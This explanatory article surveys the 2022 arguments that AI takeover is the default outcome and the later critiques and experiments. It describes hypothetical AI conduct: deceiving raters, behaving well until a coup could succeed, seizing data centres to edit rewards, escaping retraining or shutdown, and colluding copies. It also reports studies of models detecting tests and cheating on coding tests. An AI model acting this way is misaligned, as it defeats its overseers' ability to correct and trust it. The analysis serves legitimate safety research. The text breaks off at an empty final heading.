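# The 2022 arguments that AI takeover is the default outcome: Karnofsky, Cotra, Ngo and Carlsmith

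## What did the four texts claim, and why did they think AI could win?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, by force or otherwise. Four texts on the subject appeared or reached a wider readership between June and August 2022. Together they argue that companies could cause a takeover by building advanced AI with ordinary methods, without anyone wanting it.

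Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in June 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. That summer, two other authors considered whether AI systems would try. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published on 18 July, Ajeya Cotra followed an imaginary company through the training of one powerful model and concluded that the model would probably end up seizing control. Richard Ngo argued in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, published on 11 August and posted as a preprint on 30 August, that realistic training could plausibly give AI systems goals their makers never intended. Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely the whole chain of events is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an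 Existential Risk?*, the oldest of the four texts, which he made public in April 2021 and posted as a preprint in June 2022.

All four authors focus mainly on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers call the score "reward", and they speak of human feedback when it is based on people's judgements.

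Training rewards what the judges notice, which can differ from what the designers wanted. Ngo's example is a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people giving the scores. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with its designers' intentions. The claw's misalignment was harmless. The worry about takeover comes from instrumental convergence, the further thesis that survival, resources and freedom from interference help with almost any final goal. Cotra argues that a system would do better if nobody could overrule it, whether its goal was high reward alone or something else entirely.

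### Four meanings of "default"

The authors all describe what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, but they attach different claims to that condition.

Cotra calls takeover the "best-guess default absent specific efforts to prevent it". More precisely, she considers it "more likely than not" under three assumptions: companies race ahead, existing training methods scale far enough, and developers take only basic precautions against takeover. She adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions to see what the danger looks like before anyone acts on it, without asserting that they are true.

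Ngo writes that without "substantial action to prevent it", artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work) will likely pursue goals that are very undesirable from a human point of view. He calls the consequences "potentially catastrophic", which is weaker than saying that catastrophe is likely.

In a June 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky set aside the question of why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to do it, and considered what would follow. He used "by default" there mainly to mean that businesses would create huge numbers of AI systems and place them throughout the economy, because doing so is profitable. Only the follow-up, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, argued that disaster is likely by default, if today's methods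 lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

Carlsmith estimated the chance of the whole sequence happening by 2070, taking human precautions and reactions into account. His estimate was about 5% at first and more than 10% after a revision, both far below 50%. This is consistent with Cotra's claim that takeover is "more likely than not", because her claim applies only if her conditions hold. If, for illustration, the conditions had a 15% chance of holding and takeover had a 60% chance when they did, the overall risk would be 9%, plus any risk of takeover when the conditions fail.

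The four texts are also not independent opinions, because the four writers had been talking to one another for years. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led. Karnofsky published Cotra's essay on his blog and took the figures for his central calculation from an earlier report of hers. Ngo, who was at OpenAI, modelled his presentation on Cotra's and cited Carlsmith, and Carlsmith thanked the other three for their input on his report.

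### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Before 2022, the usual argument that this could happen relied on superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a system with "cognitive superpowers" that researches better versions of itself until it far exceeds human ability. It can then break into computers worldwide, manipulate people, grow rich and design weapons that no army can match, and it plans well enough never to attempt a takeover that people could detect and stop.

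Karnofsky does not reject this account, but he thinks the danger does not depend on it. Many readers doubt that extra intelligence gives that much power, and he would rather not rest the argument on that claim. In a later interview, Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he said one could make the entire case while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. Systems as capable as the most capable people would be enough, since software, unlike a person, can be copied.

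The calculation on Cold Takes starts from the fact that training a large model costs far more than running it. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a developer trains a single system able to do roughly anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He supposes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The same amount of computation that produced the system could then run it for

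10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is a little over 300 million years. Spread over one year, that is about 300 million copies. The world's working-age population is around 5 billion, so the developer would have a workforce about 6% as large, and more than a hundred times the size of the United States armed forces with their reserves.

Both inputs are assumptions based on Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain as a yardstick for how much computation transformative AI might need. Transformative AI means AI that speeds up science and technology enough to change the world at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. For the computation needed to run a copy, Karnofsky uses a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. For training, he uses ten times her central estimate of the computation a developer could afford in 2036, which is at about the 30th percentile of one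 of her distributions for what training would require. He notes that using her central values throughout would give an even larger population, at a later date. The population depends only on the ratio of the two inputs, so an error of a factor of ten in either one changes it by a factor of ten. His count is low in one way, because a copy can work all 168 hours of the week, so 300 million copies would put in the hours of more than a billion full-time employees.

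This is only the starting population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky explained the second mechanism in his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more resources, and more resources meant more people, so growth sped up. This loop broke when, as people got richer, they stopped having more children. AI could restart it, because if the copies double their own efficiency, twice as many of them can look for the next doubling. He expects physical experiments and construction to slow some of this down.

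A commenter on the cross-posted version objected that if training consumes a developer's whole budget, nothing is left to run the copies. The reply was that investors who paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it had worked, and that falling hardware costs would soon let somebody afford both.

### What a developer can run today

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that models could do at the time. The researchers based this on tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours gets through perhaps 240,000, so that output would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 often used far more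 tokens than this rate implies on software jobs of known length, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million.

Karnofsky's own method gives a lower figure. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had enough hardware for running models to perform about 10^25 operations a day. That supports a little over a million copies if each needs 10^14 operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed. The figure of 300 million is higher mostly because he imagined a training run of 10^30 operations, which would take the same hardware about 270 years. If human-level AI arrives after a much smaller training run, his first population shrinks in proportion. However, this is offset by the lower computation each copy may need. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply roughly 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 operations per second at the speed of human thought, at most a twentieth of what Karnofsky assumed, so the same hardware could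 run more copies.

The 2025 estimate is already old, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the AI hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees using the most capable models. The number of agents running at once would be 33 to 171 million, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These totals cover the whole industry. For a single leading company at the end of 2027, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects about a million AI copies thinking at 50 times human speed, using 6% of the company's computing power.

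So Karnofsky's number was far too high for any one developer in 2025, and about right for everyone's hardware combined two years later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has reasoned similarly; *Counting AGIs* quotes him saying that developers could reuse training hardware to run "millions of instances" of a model. None of these counts establishes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a skilled person's. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel adds dramatically to what AI can do. Karnofsky's argument requires the copies to do together what a large, skilled workforce can do, even if they never add up to a superintelligence.

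### Bodies, off switches and rival AIs

Karnofsky answers the obvious objections on Cold Takes, some of them at length in an appendix that he calls "necessarily speculative".

He answers the objection that software has no body by imagining highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. Their population is as large as ours and growing fast. He thinks we should worry about them. Like AI systems, they could earn money, win over human helpers and operate machines remotely.

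Karnofsky concedes that people could also hinder the AI systems by switching off servers, and that if the systems' intentions became obvious early, governments could shut down or attack the few places that house most of the servers. His scenario therefore depends on the systems behaving well until some of them have computing power that humans can't reach, either because human allies own it on their behalf or because a company doesn't know what its own machines are doing. By then, a general shutdown would also deprive people of AI systems they had come to rely on. In his view, keeping AI scarce would not remove the problem, because a single escaped system would have plenty of room to copy itself if most of the world's computing power were idle or used for other work.

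Others expect a balance of power, since many companies and governments will have their own AI. Karnofsky answers that the outcome depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of humans. This holds only if the AI systems are all on one side, which people who expect a balance of power deny.

He expects some warning signs, and compares the situation to a revolution, in which a quiet population can quickly turn to open revolt once people see that others will join and that they could succeed. A commenter pointed out that humans would have the same reason to band together against the machines, and a stronger common interest than the parties to most civil wars, but admitted that humanity's record on global problems is not perfect. The comparison is also weak because subjects find it hard to act together, so most governments have stayed in power most of the time even though nearly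 all of them were outnumbered.

### Would the copies act together?

Everything above depends on the AI systems coordinating against people. Karnofsky openly assumed in June 2022 that they would, and he said little about how beyond suggesting, in a footnote on Cold Takes, that they could email each other.

Commenters asked why the AI systems would share a cause in the first place, which is harder to explain than how they would have the means to pursue one. Systems built for different purposes in different firms might have goals as varied as people's, and even a small difference in goals might wreck cooperation between two single-minded optimisers. Someone replying in the discussion conceded that there is no clear answer, but called the chance of common goals "at least reasonably high" because similar training should make AI systems more like one another than like humans.

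However, whether AI systems would cooperate depends on their goals as well as their resemblance. Even identical copies of a model would be rivals if each wanted a high score for itself, but they would be natural allies if they all wanted some state of the world that any of them could bring about. The population figures aren't evidence about which kind of goal training produces, or whether it produces lasting goals at all. The systems would also have to find each other and agree on when to act while people, and other AI systems working for people, read their messages.

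Karnofsky later put more weight on this. By July 2025, when 80,000 Hours released its interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he was working at Anthropic, an AI company of which his wife is president, so he has a large financial stake in it. Asked in the interview whether takeover would be easy or hard, he guessed that many of the obstacles would lie in coordination, for instance between AI systems at different companies. If nearly all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons, he thought humanity would be in "a whole tonne of trouble".

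He thought the best strategy for such systems would be to act helpful and honest and wait while people hand over more and more of the economy, so people may get no clear warning. But waiting is risky for a model, because its developer will soon replace it with a newer one that may not share its goals. Good safety research leaves it even less time. He also imagined being an AI system that wanted to take over the world. With three other AI systems watching him and someone probing the inside of his brain, even somewhat effectively, he would feel that his cause was "pretty hopeless".

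In 2022 he had argued that human-level systems could defeat everyone if they acted together, and had doubted that turning off servers or any other single measure would stop them. By 2025 he expected fairly little trouble from systems of roughly human ability. He saw no particular reason why they would want to take over the world completely, given how companies were training them, or why they could succeed against modest precautions if they did. He guessed that people would get useful work out of them, and thought that even a few months of it could possibly yield far more alignment research than people have done in all of history. He did not extend this view to systems far beyond human ability, and said that if one of those is out to get you, at some point "you are just in a lot of trouble".

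## Why would ordinary training produce an AI that seizes control?

In his argument from numbers, Karnofsky assumed that AI systems would turn on humanity. Cotra tried to explain why they might, even if companies used only the training methods they already had in 2022. She followed an imaginary company, Magma, as it trained a model called Alex to do scientific research, and at each stage she asked which behaviour would earn the most reward.

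### What Cotra assumed

Cotra's conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first, "racing forward", is that companies keep training the most powerful models they can and do not pause before reaching one that could defeat humanity. The second, "HFDT scales far", is that human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) needs only bigger models and harder tasks to produce AI that advances science by itself. In HFDT, developers train one large model on many hard tasks and reward it based on human judgement and other measures. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard on everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a model that deletes a codebase, but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

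Cotra finds the second assumption plausible and does not defend it. She adopts the other two to set aside the question of how people would react to warning signs, but she also takes them seriously. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race for it and everyone else to feel pressure to keep up. Her overall estimate was much lower than her conditional one. In a reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, she put her probability of doom from AI at "something like 25%".

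Cotra's story is also simpler than the future she expected. She thought slower progress was more likely, with specialised models sharing the work and developers training them continuously while people used them. She argues that her conclusion still holds in such cases, with the possible exception of those where other models are nearly as capable as Alex and might supervise it better than people can.

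### How Alex learns to play the training game

Alex takes in the image on a computer screen and outputs keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person would do at the computer, and then uses reinforcement learning. Alex works through separate episodes, each a long series of actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward it earns by the end of the episode. Alex solves maths problems, plays games, writes software, answers questions and gives business advice. Magma's raters try to reward good conduct, and may give a win achieved by cheating a much lower score than an honest loss.

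This training makes Alex broadly competent. A model can't predict everything accurately by memorising, so it has to learn general principles, such as how causes lead to effects and how people think. The later tasks reward long plans and unexpected solutions, which Magma wants because research needs them.

Alex also acquires situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself, its training and the people who judge it. Cotra thinks this takes no special insight, because a model that can automate machine-learning research knows how companies train models like itself, and thousands of human ratings contain information about what the raters like and what they overlook. Magma would probably teach it such facts anyway, to make it a better assistant. She compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows that drinking habits after work affect who makes partner.

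From here on, Alex gets the most reward by doing what Cotra calls playing the training game, which means looking good to the evaluators while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that is rewarded more. In her clearest example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun but would score better by hiding it. In milder cases, Alex might flatter its raters, or make a supply chain more efficient day to day but fragile in a rare crisis. Advertisers and politicians do this sort of thing all the time, and Cotra doesn't consider it a catastrophe in the laboratory. She worries that Magma has not trained Alex to be straightforwardly honest, and that whatever strategy Alex has learned instead will carry over to situations where much more is at stake.

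### Why the obvious remedies change the game without ending it

An illustration with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a successful cheat gains 1 point compared with honest work and a detected one costs 9. If the chance of detection is p, the average gain from cheating is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p,

which is positive whenever p is below 10%. Now give a model 100 chances to cheat, of which 90 carry a 50% chance of detection and 10 carry a 2% chance. Never cheating scores 0. Always cheating scores −352 on average. Cheating only in the ten safe cases scores +8, so "cheat only when safe" beats "never cheat", even though the raters punish cheating severely and catch almost half of all attempts.

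A penalty of 99 would remove the gain from dishonesty in those ten cases too, but dishonesty would still gain on average in any case with a chance of detection below 1%. The argument also requires situational awareness, because the model must be able to tell safe cases from risky ones. If it can't, every attempt carries the average risk of about 45%, and honesty scores better.

In her appendices, Cotra considers several ways of changing these odds. One is to use better raters, who catch more. Magma could have well-informed people grade how Alex treats less informed ones. For example, sixth-graders could judge how honest Alex is with third-graders, ninth-graders could judge how honest it is with sixth-graders, and so on. But the series has to stop at the best raters Magma can find, and Alex could behave as if they were always watching while exploiting whatever they get wrong.

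More varied tasks would make Alex less sure who is judging it and how. In one experiment Cotra cites, researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, but the gem was always yellow, and the agent learned to seek yellow things. Gems of many colours would probably have prevented this, and if raters had different biases, those might likewise cancel out. She accepts that Alex would often be more honest as a result. But flattery works on nearly everyone, and a model that constantly meets unfamiliar situations gets more practice at working out what earns reward in each.

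In adversarial tests, Magma would stage tempting opportunities and penalise Alex for taking them. Alex would then pass up some real opportunities for fear of a trap. But people can only stage opportunities they understand. If Alex finds a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that nobody at Magma has, it can be fairly confident that nobody planted the flaw.

Magma could also go back and lower the reward for bad behaviour it discovers later. Cotra expects Alex to respond by aiming for the reward that remains after all corrections. Asking Alex to justify its actions would help in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to produce, but much less in economics or policy, where the most persuasive argument is often wrong.

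She expects these measures to remove most everyday misbehaviour, so that Alex eventually passes every safety test Magma can devise. Even then, honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if the training contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more. She thinks less established methods, such as giving feedback on a model's internal computation, might be safer, but she leaves them out.

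### Two routes to a takeover

Magma now connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of its AI to the internet, and their number and ability grow quickly through the kind of feedback loop Karnofsky described. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened until 2022. The staff can't judge individual decisions, so they can reward only broad results, such as rising profits or people seeming better off.

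Cotra argues that Alex would end up taking over whether it wants reward or something else. If it wants reward, it can get more by controlling the process that produces it. It might seize the data centre and edit the scores, force the raters to enter high ones, or deceive people about what it is doing. She stresses that this would be successful generalisation, because Alex would be doing in a new setting what Magma trained it to do. Training might instead leave Alex with motives that nobody chose, much as evolution selected humans for reproductive success but left them wanting money, prestige and companionship. Alex would then still have reason to escape a company that can retrain it or shut it down.

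One reader objected that seizing a data centre would be far easier than seizing control of humanity. Cotra replied that the first leads towards the second, because people would try to take the data centre back. In another reply, she said that takeover need not mean killing everyone. She used the word to mean doing whatever would keep humans from regaining control, which might involve violence on the scale of past colonial conquests.

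A more serious difficulty is how far ahead Alex looks. Its training adds up reward only to the end of an episode, and a model that cared about nothing later would have little use for permanent control. Peter McCluskey, another reader, thought that concern for near-term results would be easier to train. Cotra answered that Magma would naturally wait as long as possible to settle each reward, revising it as more information came in, and that this would push Alex to think further ahead. McCluskey took this to mean that Alex might care about results months away, which he called "somewhat close" to what a major danger would require. So the route through reward depends on how long a company keeps revising its scores, and the other route also needs goals far enough in the future to make power useful.

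Cotra thinks Alex is more likely to want to help people than to have a random goal such as making paperclips, because helpfulness would have earned reward early in training. But so would curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly. A helpful Alex that was always honest would also have earned less reward, so training would have pushed it to play the training game anyway. By the end, it would behave in the laboratory exactly like a model with quite different goals, and Magma's data would give no reason to expect the helpful one.

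Cotra argues that an AI could seize control even if, like most people, it had scruples about harming others. She points out that people living under the near-total control of a group with different values would not have to be psychopaths to revolt. Scruples might lead Alex, the AI in her scenario, to limit the damage it did while taking over, but in her view it would need something closer to Stockholm syndrome to leave humans fully in charge.

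Cotra argues that training would teach Alex to wait until a coup is likely to succeed. If Alex tried too early and failed, Magma would give it a large negative reward and train against similar behaviour, but after a successful coup nobody could penalise it. This argument assumes that the penalty would teach Alex about timing rather than make it averse to seizing power at all, which again depends on how training generalises.

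### Does training find whatever scores highest?

The argument depends on a step from "this behaviour earns more reward" to "the model will learn it". When Cotra writes that Alex has an incentive to play the training game, she means only that playing it would earn more reward. She argues separately that training would teach Alex to play it.

Gradient descent, the training procedure, improves a network through many small adjustments, not by comparing every possible strategy and picking the best. A commenter who writes as TurnTrout asked why training should make a model value reward for its own sake. Cotra replied that her claim was "behavioral". She took no position on what Alex would value, and claimed only that training would favour working out what earns the most reward over always being nice. TurnTrout objected that a model would not adopt that strategy unless reward already motivated it.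 Some neuroscientists, for example, know that stimulating the brain's reward system directly would be intensely rewarding, but they don't wire up their own heads. Cotra answered briefly that gradient descent, not the designers, would do the selecting.

Another commenter thought the pressure would be weak once a model had habits that nearly always pleased its raters. Cotra answered that in basically every complex task a model could do a little better by being slightly less than forthright, so the pressure would never stop. The commenter found this "pretty convincing", but still wondered whether the pursuit of reward would come to drive all of the model's behavior or remain one tendency among several. This matters for takeover because a model that slightly distorts the truth to please a rater may have other habits that stop it from doing anything worse.

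Cotra also considers reasons why training might favor honesty even when it earns less reward. Honesty might be simpler than sustained deception, but she doubts that this would outweigh a consistent loss of reward. Alex might also learn that deception is wrong early on, while it is still easy to catch, as children learn not to steal. But she thinks Alex would already know so much from its prediction training that it might pursue reward almost immediately, and that steady rewards for deception would erode any early aversion to it. Some researchers argue that gradient descent works surprisingly well. Cotra replies that it is surprisingly good at producing high reward, which is what she fears.

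These are arguments about which of two forces is stronger, and she had no measurement of either. She did describe experimental evidence that would move her views a lot, if researchers produced it in large quantities and in many domains:

1. Show that a model has some capability after its initial training, such as recognising red.
2. Describe reinforcement learning that should encourage it to use that capability, such as a reward for approaching red objects.
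3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects, because gradient descent finds that more natural.
4. Show that the prediction was correct.

Cotra reasons that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short, and should be able to predict other such failures. This puts a heavy burden on optimists, because training might fail to find the deceptive strategy for reasons nobody could have predicted. A lack of successful predictions is therefore not evidence that training will find it. In the comments, she added that she would also count it as evidence if a motive survived later training against it. If a model first learned to pursue red things and kept doing so after heavy reward for pursuing blue ones, she would find it more plausible that an honest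 motive could last.

### Ngo's account of goals

Karnofsky's later *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* retold the argument for general readers. Ngo wrote for people who knew machine learning, and he paid more attention to what goes on inside the network.

Ngo distinguishes two ways a trained system might choose its actions. It follows heuristics if it goes from a representation of its situation to an action without representing the action's outcome. It pursues goals if it represents possible outcomes and chooses actions by how highly it values those outcomes. A chess player who castles early out of habit is following a heuristic, while one who compares the positions that would result from different moves is pursuing a goal. Ngo thought most systems in 2022 worked mainly by heuristics. He expected goals to become more important as systems acted coherently over longer periods, because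 he found it hard to imagine sophisticated strategies without some sense of what they were for.

Ngo's story then has three phases, without sharp boundaries. In the first, the system learns a mixture of goals from imperfect rewards. Some are goals the designers want, such as honesty and obedience. Others come from the way people supervise the system, such as giving answers that merely sound plausible. Still others are useful in many tasks, such as making money or satisfying curiosity. Since the system can't yet deceive people in complex ways, he expects the good goals to guide most of its behaviour at this stage.

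Situational awareness changes this in the second phase. Wherever the raters make mistakes, a system that aims directly at reward collects reward that an honest system passes up. A system that wants money in the long run also has reason to score well now, because people will then trust it and deploy more copies, and because high reward makes training less likely to alter its goals. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when a system behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal. Ngo adds that bad short-term goals are less likely to survive, because people notice them early and penalise them.

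By the third phase, the system is too capable for people to supervise, and AI supervisors might collude with it. Its behaviour now depends on how its existing goals extend to larger scales, with more resources and longer periods. Goals such as "understand the world" have no natural stopping point, and power is useful for almost any goal on that scale.

Ngo doubts that good goals would grow in the same way, for reasons that depend on the kind of goal. Constraints such as obedience fail because a more intelligent system finds more ways around them. It could manipulate people into giving only the orders that suit it, and most ways of extending "obey humans" to new situations would not rule out every form of manipulation. Positive goals such as human wellbeing fail because a system that isn't also obedient has no reason to let people correct its idea of wellbeing, so its designers would have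 to get that idea right in advance.

The argument about constraints relies on the number of possible generalisations, which doesn't show which one training will favour. A later version of the paper, which Ngo wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, includes evidence against the argument. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French as well, so obedience can spread beyond the cases used in training. The three reply that small differences between a system's values and ours are enough to cause trouble. If a system wants money and has learned a version of honesty slightly different from ours, a wide search for ways to make money will probably turn up some that it classes as honest and we don't.

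### From "will likely" to "could"

In August 2022, Ngo used the words "will likely" in his main claim about undesirable goals. In an early abstract, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann changed this to "could learn to pursue" and wrote of "a case for expecting" it. They presented the version published at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, as an examination of how hard it is to align AI systems, and again wrote that these systems "could" learn to act deceptively. The May 2025 revision kept "could" in its abstract.

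The weaker verb matters because it is much easier to show that ordinary training could produce a power-seeking system than to show that it probably would. But in the body of the revised paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann still write that highly capable systems "will likely develop, and act on" some misaligned goals of broad scope. They speculate that such systems could then gain enough power to threaten humanity, but they give no probability for this.

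## Have trained models behaved as the argument predicted?

Cotra argued that a model like Alex would have reason to seize control whether it wanted reward or something else. Critics have disputed both branches of that argument. Since 2022, researchers have also tested several of the steps leading up to it on real models, and an unplanned case involving OpenAI's own agents occurred in July 2026.

### Two objections from theory

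Alex Turner, who had questioned Cotra online as TurnTrout, objected to the first branch in a July 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that in the usual kinds of reinforcement learning, reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose you enjoy a pizza with friends. Your brain strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so you come to value pizza and friends rather than the reward signal in your brain. By the same logic, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin would learn to care about rubbish. Turner added that selecting for something doesn't always produce a mind that wants it, and like Cotra he pointed to evolution.

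Cotra used that comparison to describe her second branch, so the objection does not refute it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had shaped the essay, said that an AI would probably still want to control its reward button, if only to stop people from changing its values.

Turner has since defended his view in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He argues that when models cheat, they nearly always find an unintended way to satisfy the task, such as writing code that returns exactly the answers a test expects. A true reward optimiser, forced to choose between getting reward and finishing the task, would reliably choose reward. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic led its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed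 that a model would form its main goals before it knew what reward was, whereas language models read about reward long before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

Others doubt the original claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the real target of a broad range of algorithms. A commenter on Turner's defence suggested a middle position, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", but their idea of solving it is closer to what the scorer accepts than to what the user meant. Another commenter asked why the difference matters in practice. It matters for takeover because a model that only wants to pass its current task has little use for power afterwards, while one that values reward for its own sake could always secure more of it.

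The second branch depends partly on the idea that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so nobody should expect the helpful one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack reasoning of this kind, which they found in a later report by Carlsmith. They apply it to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit every example is

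19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of these rules give wrong answers on nearly all other sums. Judging by the count, the network should fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Bad networks can exist, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately built some that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything new. Ordinary training passes close to such networks but ends up at ones that do well on new data.

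Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of AI systems spontaneously scheming against people is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument shows that the sheer number of bad goals is poor evidence for scheming, but that isn't enough to show that scheming is so unlikely. They offer some direct reasons to doubt it, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but only briefly. A commenter also pointed out that testing a network on new sums reveals whether it has learned the wrong rule, whereas a capable schemer would give the right answers on new tests too, whatever its goal. Cotra's claim that dishonesty sometimes earns more reward doesn't depend on counting goals.

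### Do models know when someone is testing them?

Cotra expected models to understand their own situation, including who was judging them and how. There is good evidence for at least part of this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, into those two groups. A model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest.

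Some of this may reflect writing style. Every model rated text by Claude as more like real use than text by its rivals, and which model wrote the text explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues tried to correct for this. They also measured only what models can do when asked. It is harder to establish whether models consider unprompted that they might be being tested, and whether they behave differently as a result. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 4.5 model voiced such suspicions in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Several groups have altered the internal signals linked to this awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed.

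According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Good test results are less reassuring when a model can recognise a test, as Cotra expected, but such a model may still have no hidden goal.

### Do they knowingly cheat?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, mostly copies of an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task.

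Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In a later experiment, Vaid added one sentence saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 agents cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group without the sentence, though those agents, unlike the others, belonged to teams. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. This looks like the behavior Cotra described, in which models know what their designers want but disregard it once they learn what the scorer will accept. But the experiments used finished models and gave no reward for cheating, so they can't show how the tendency arose.

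Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closer to her question because they trained the models themselves. They told four models about three ways to cheat, sometimes inviting and sometimes forbidding their use, and then trained the models on coding with reinforcement learning. All four learned to cheat. Forbidding it delayed the cheating and made it rarer, but didn't prevent it. The models also learned to cheat when they knew about the testing environment from earlier documents and the instructions never mentioned cheating. In both set-ups, however, the researchers had supplied the relevant knowledge.

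Not every model cheats. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's successful cheat. It identified the fault each time, so it probably could have cheated. But which company's models cheat less may depend on the task, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

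### Does cheating spread?

Cheating spreads easily from one agent to another. When agents in Vaid's teams saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

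Cheating spreads less reliably from one task to another. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from what is in the model's context at the time, not from a lasting change in its goals.

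Takeover would require a bigger step, from cheating on tests to seriously harmful conduct, which Vaid did not test. He cites research on cheating that models learn in training, including 2025 studies by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and by Taylor and colleagues, which link such cheating to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. Those studies bear more directly on Cotra's argument, because training changes the model itself.

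### Does correction teach concealment?

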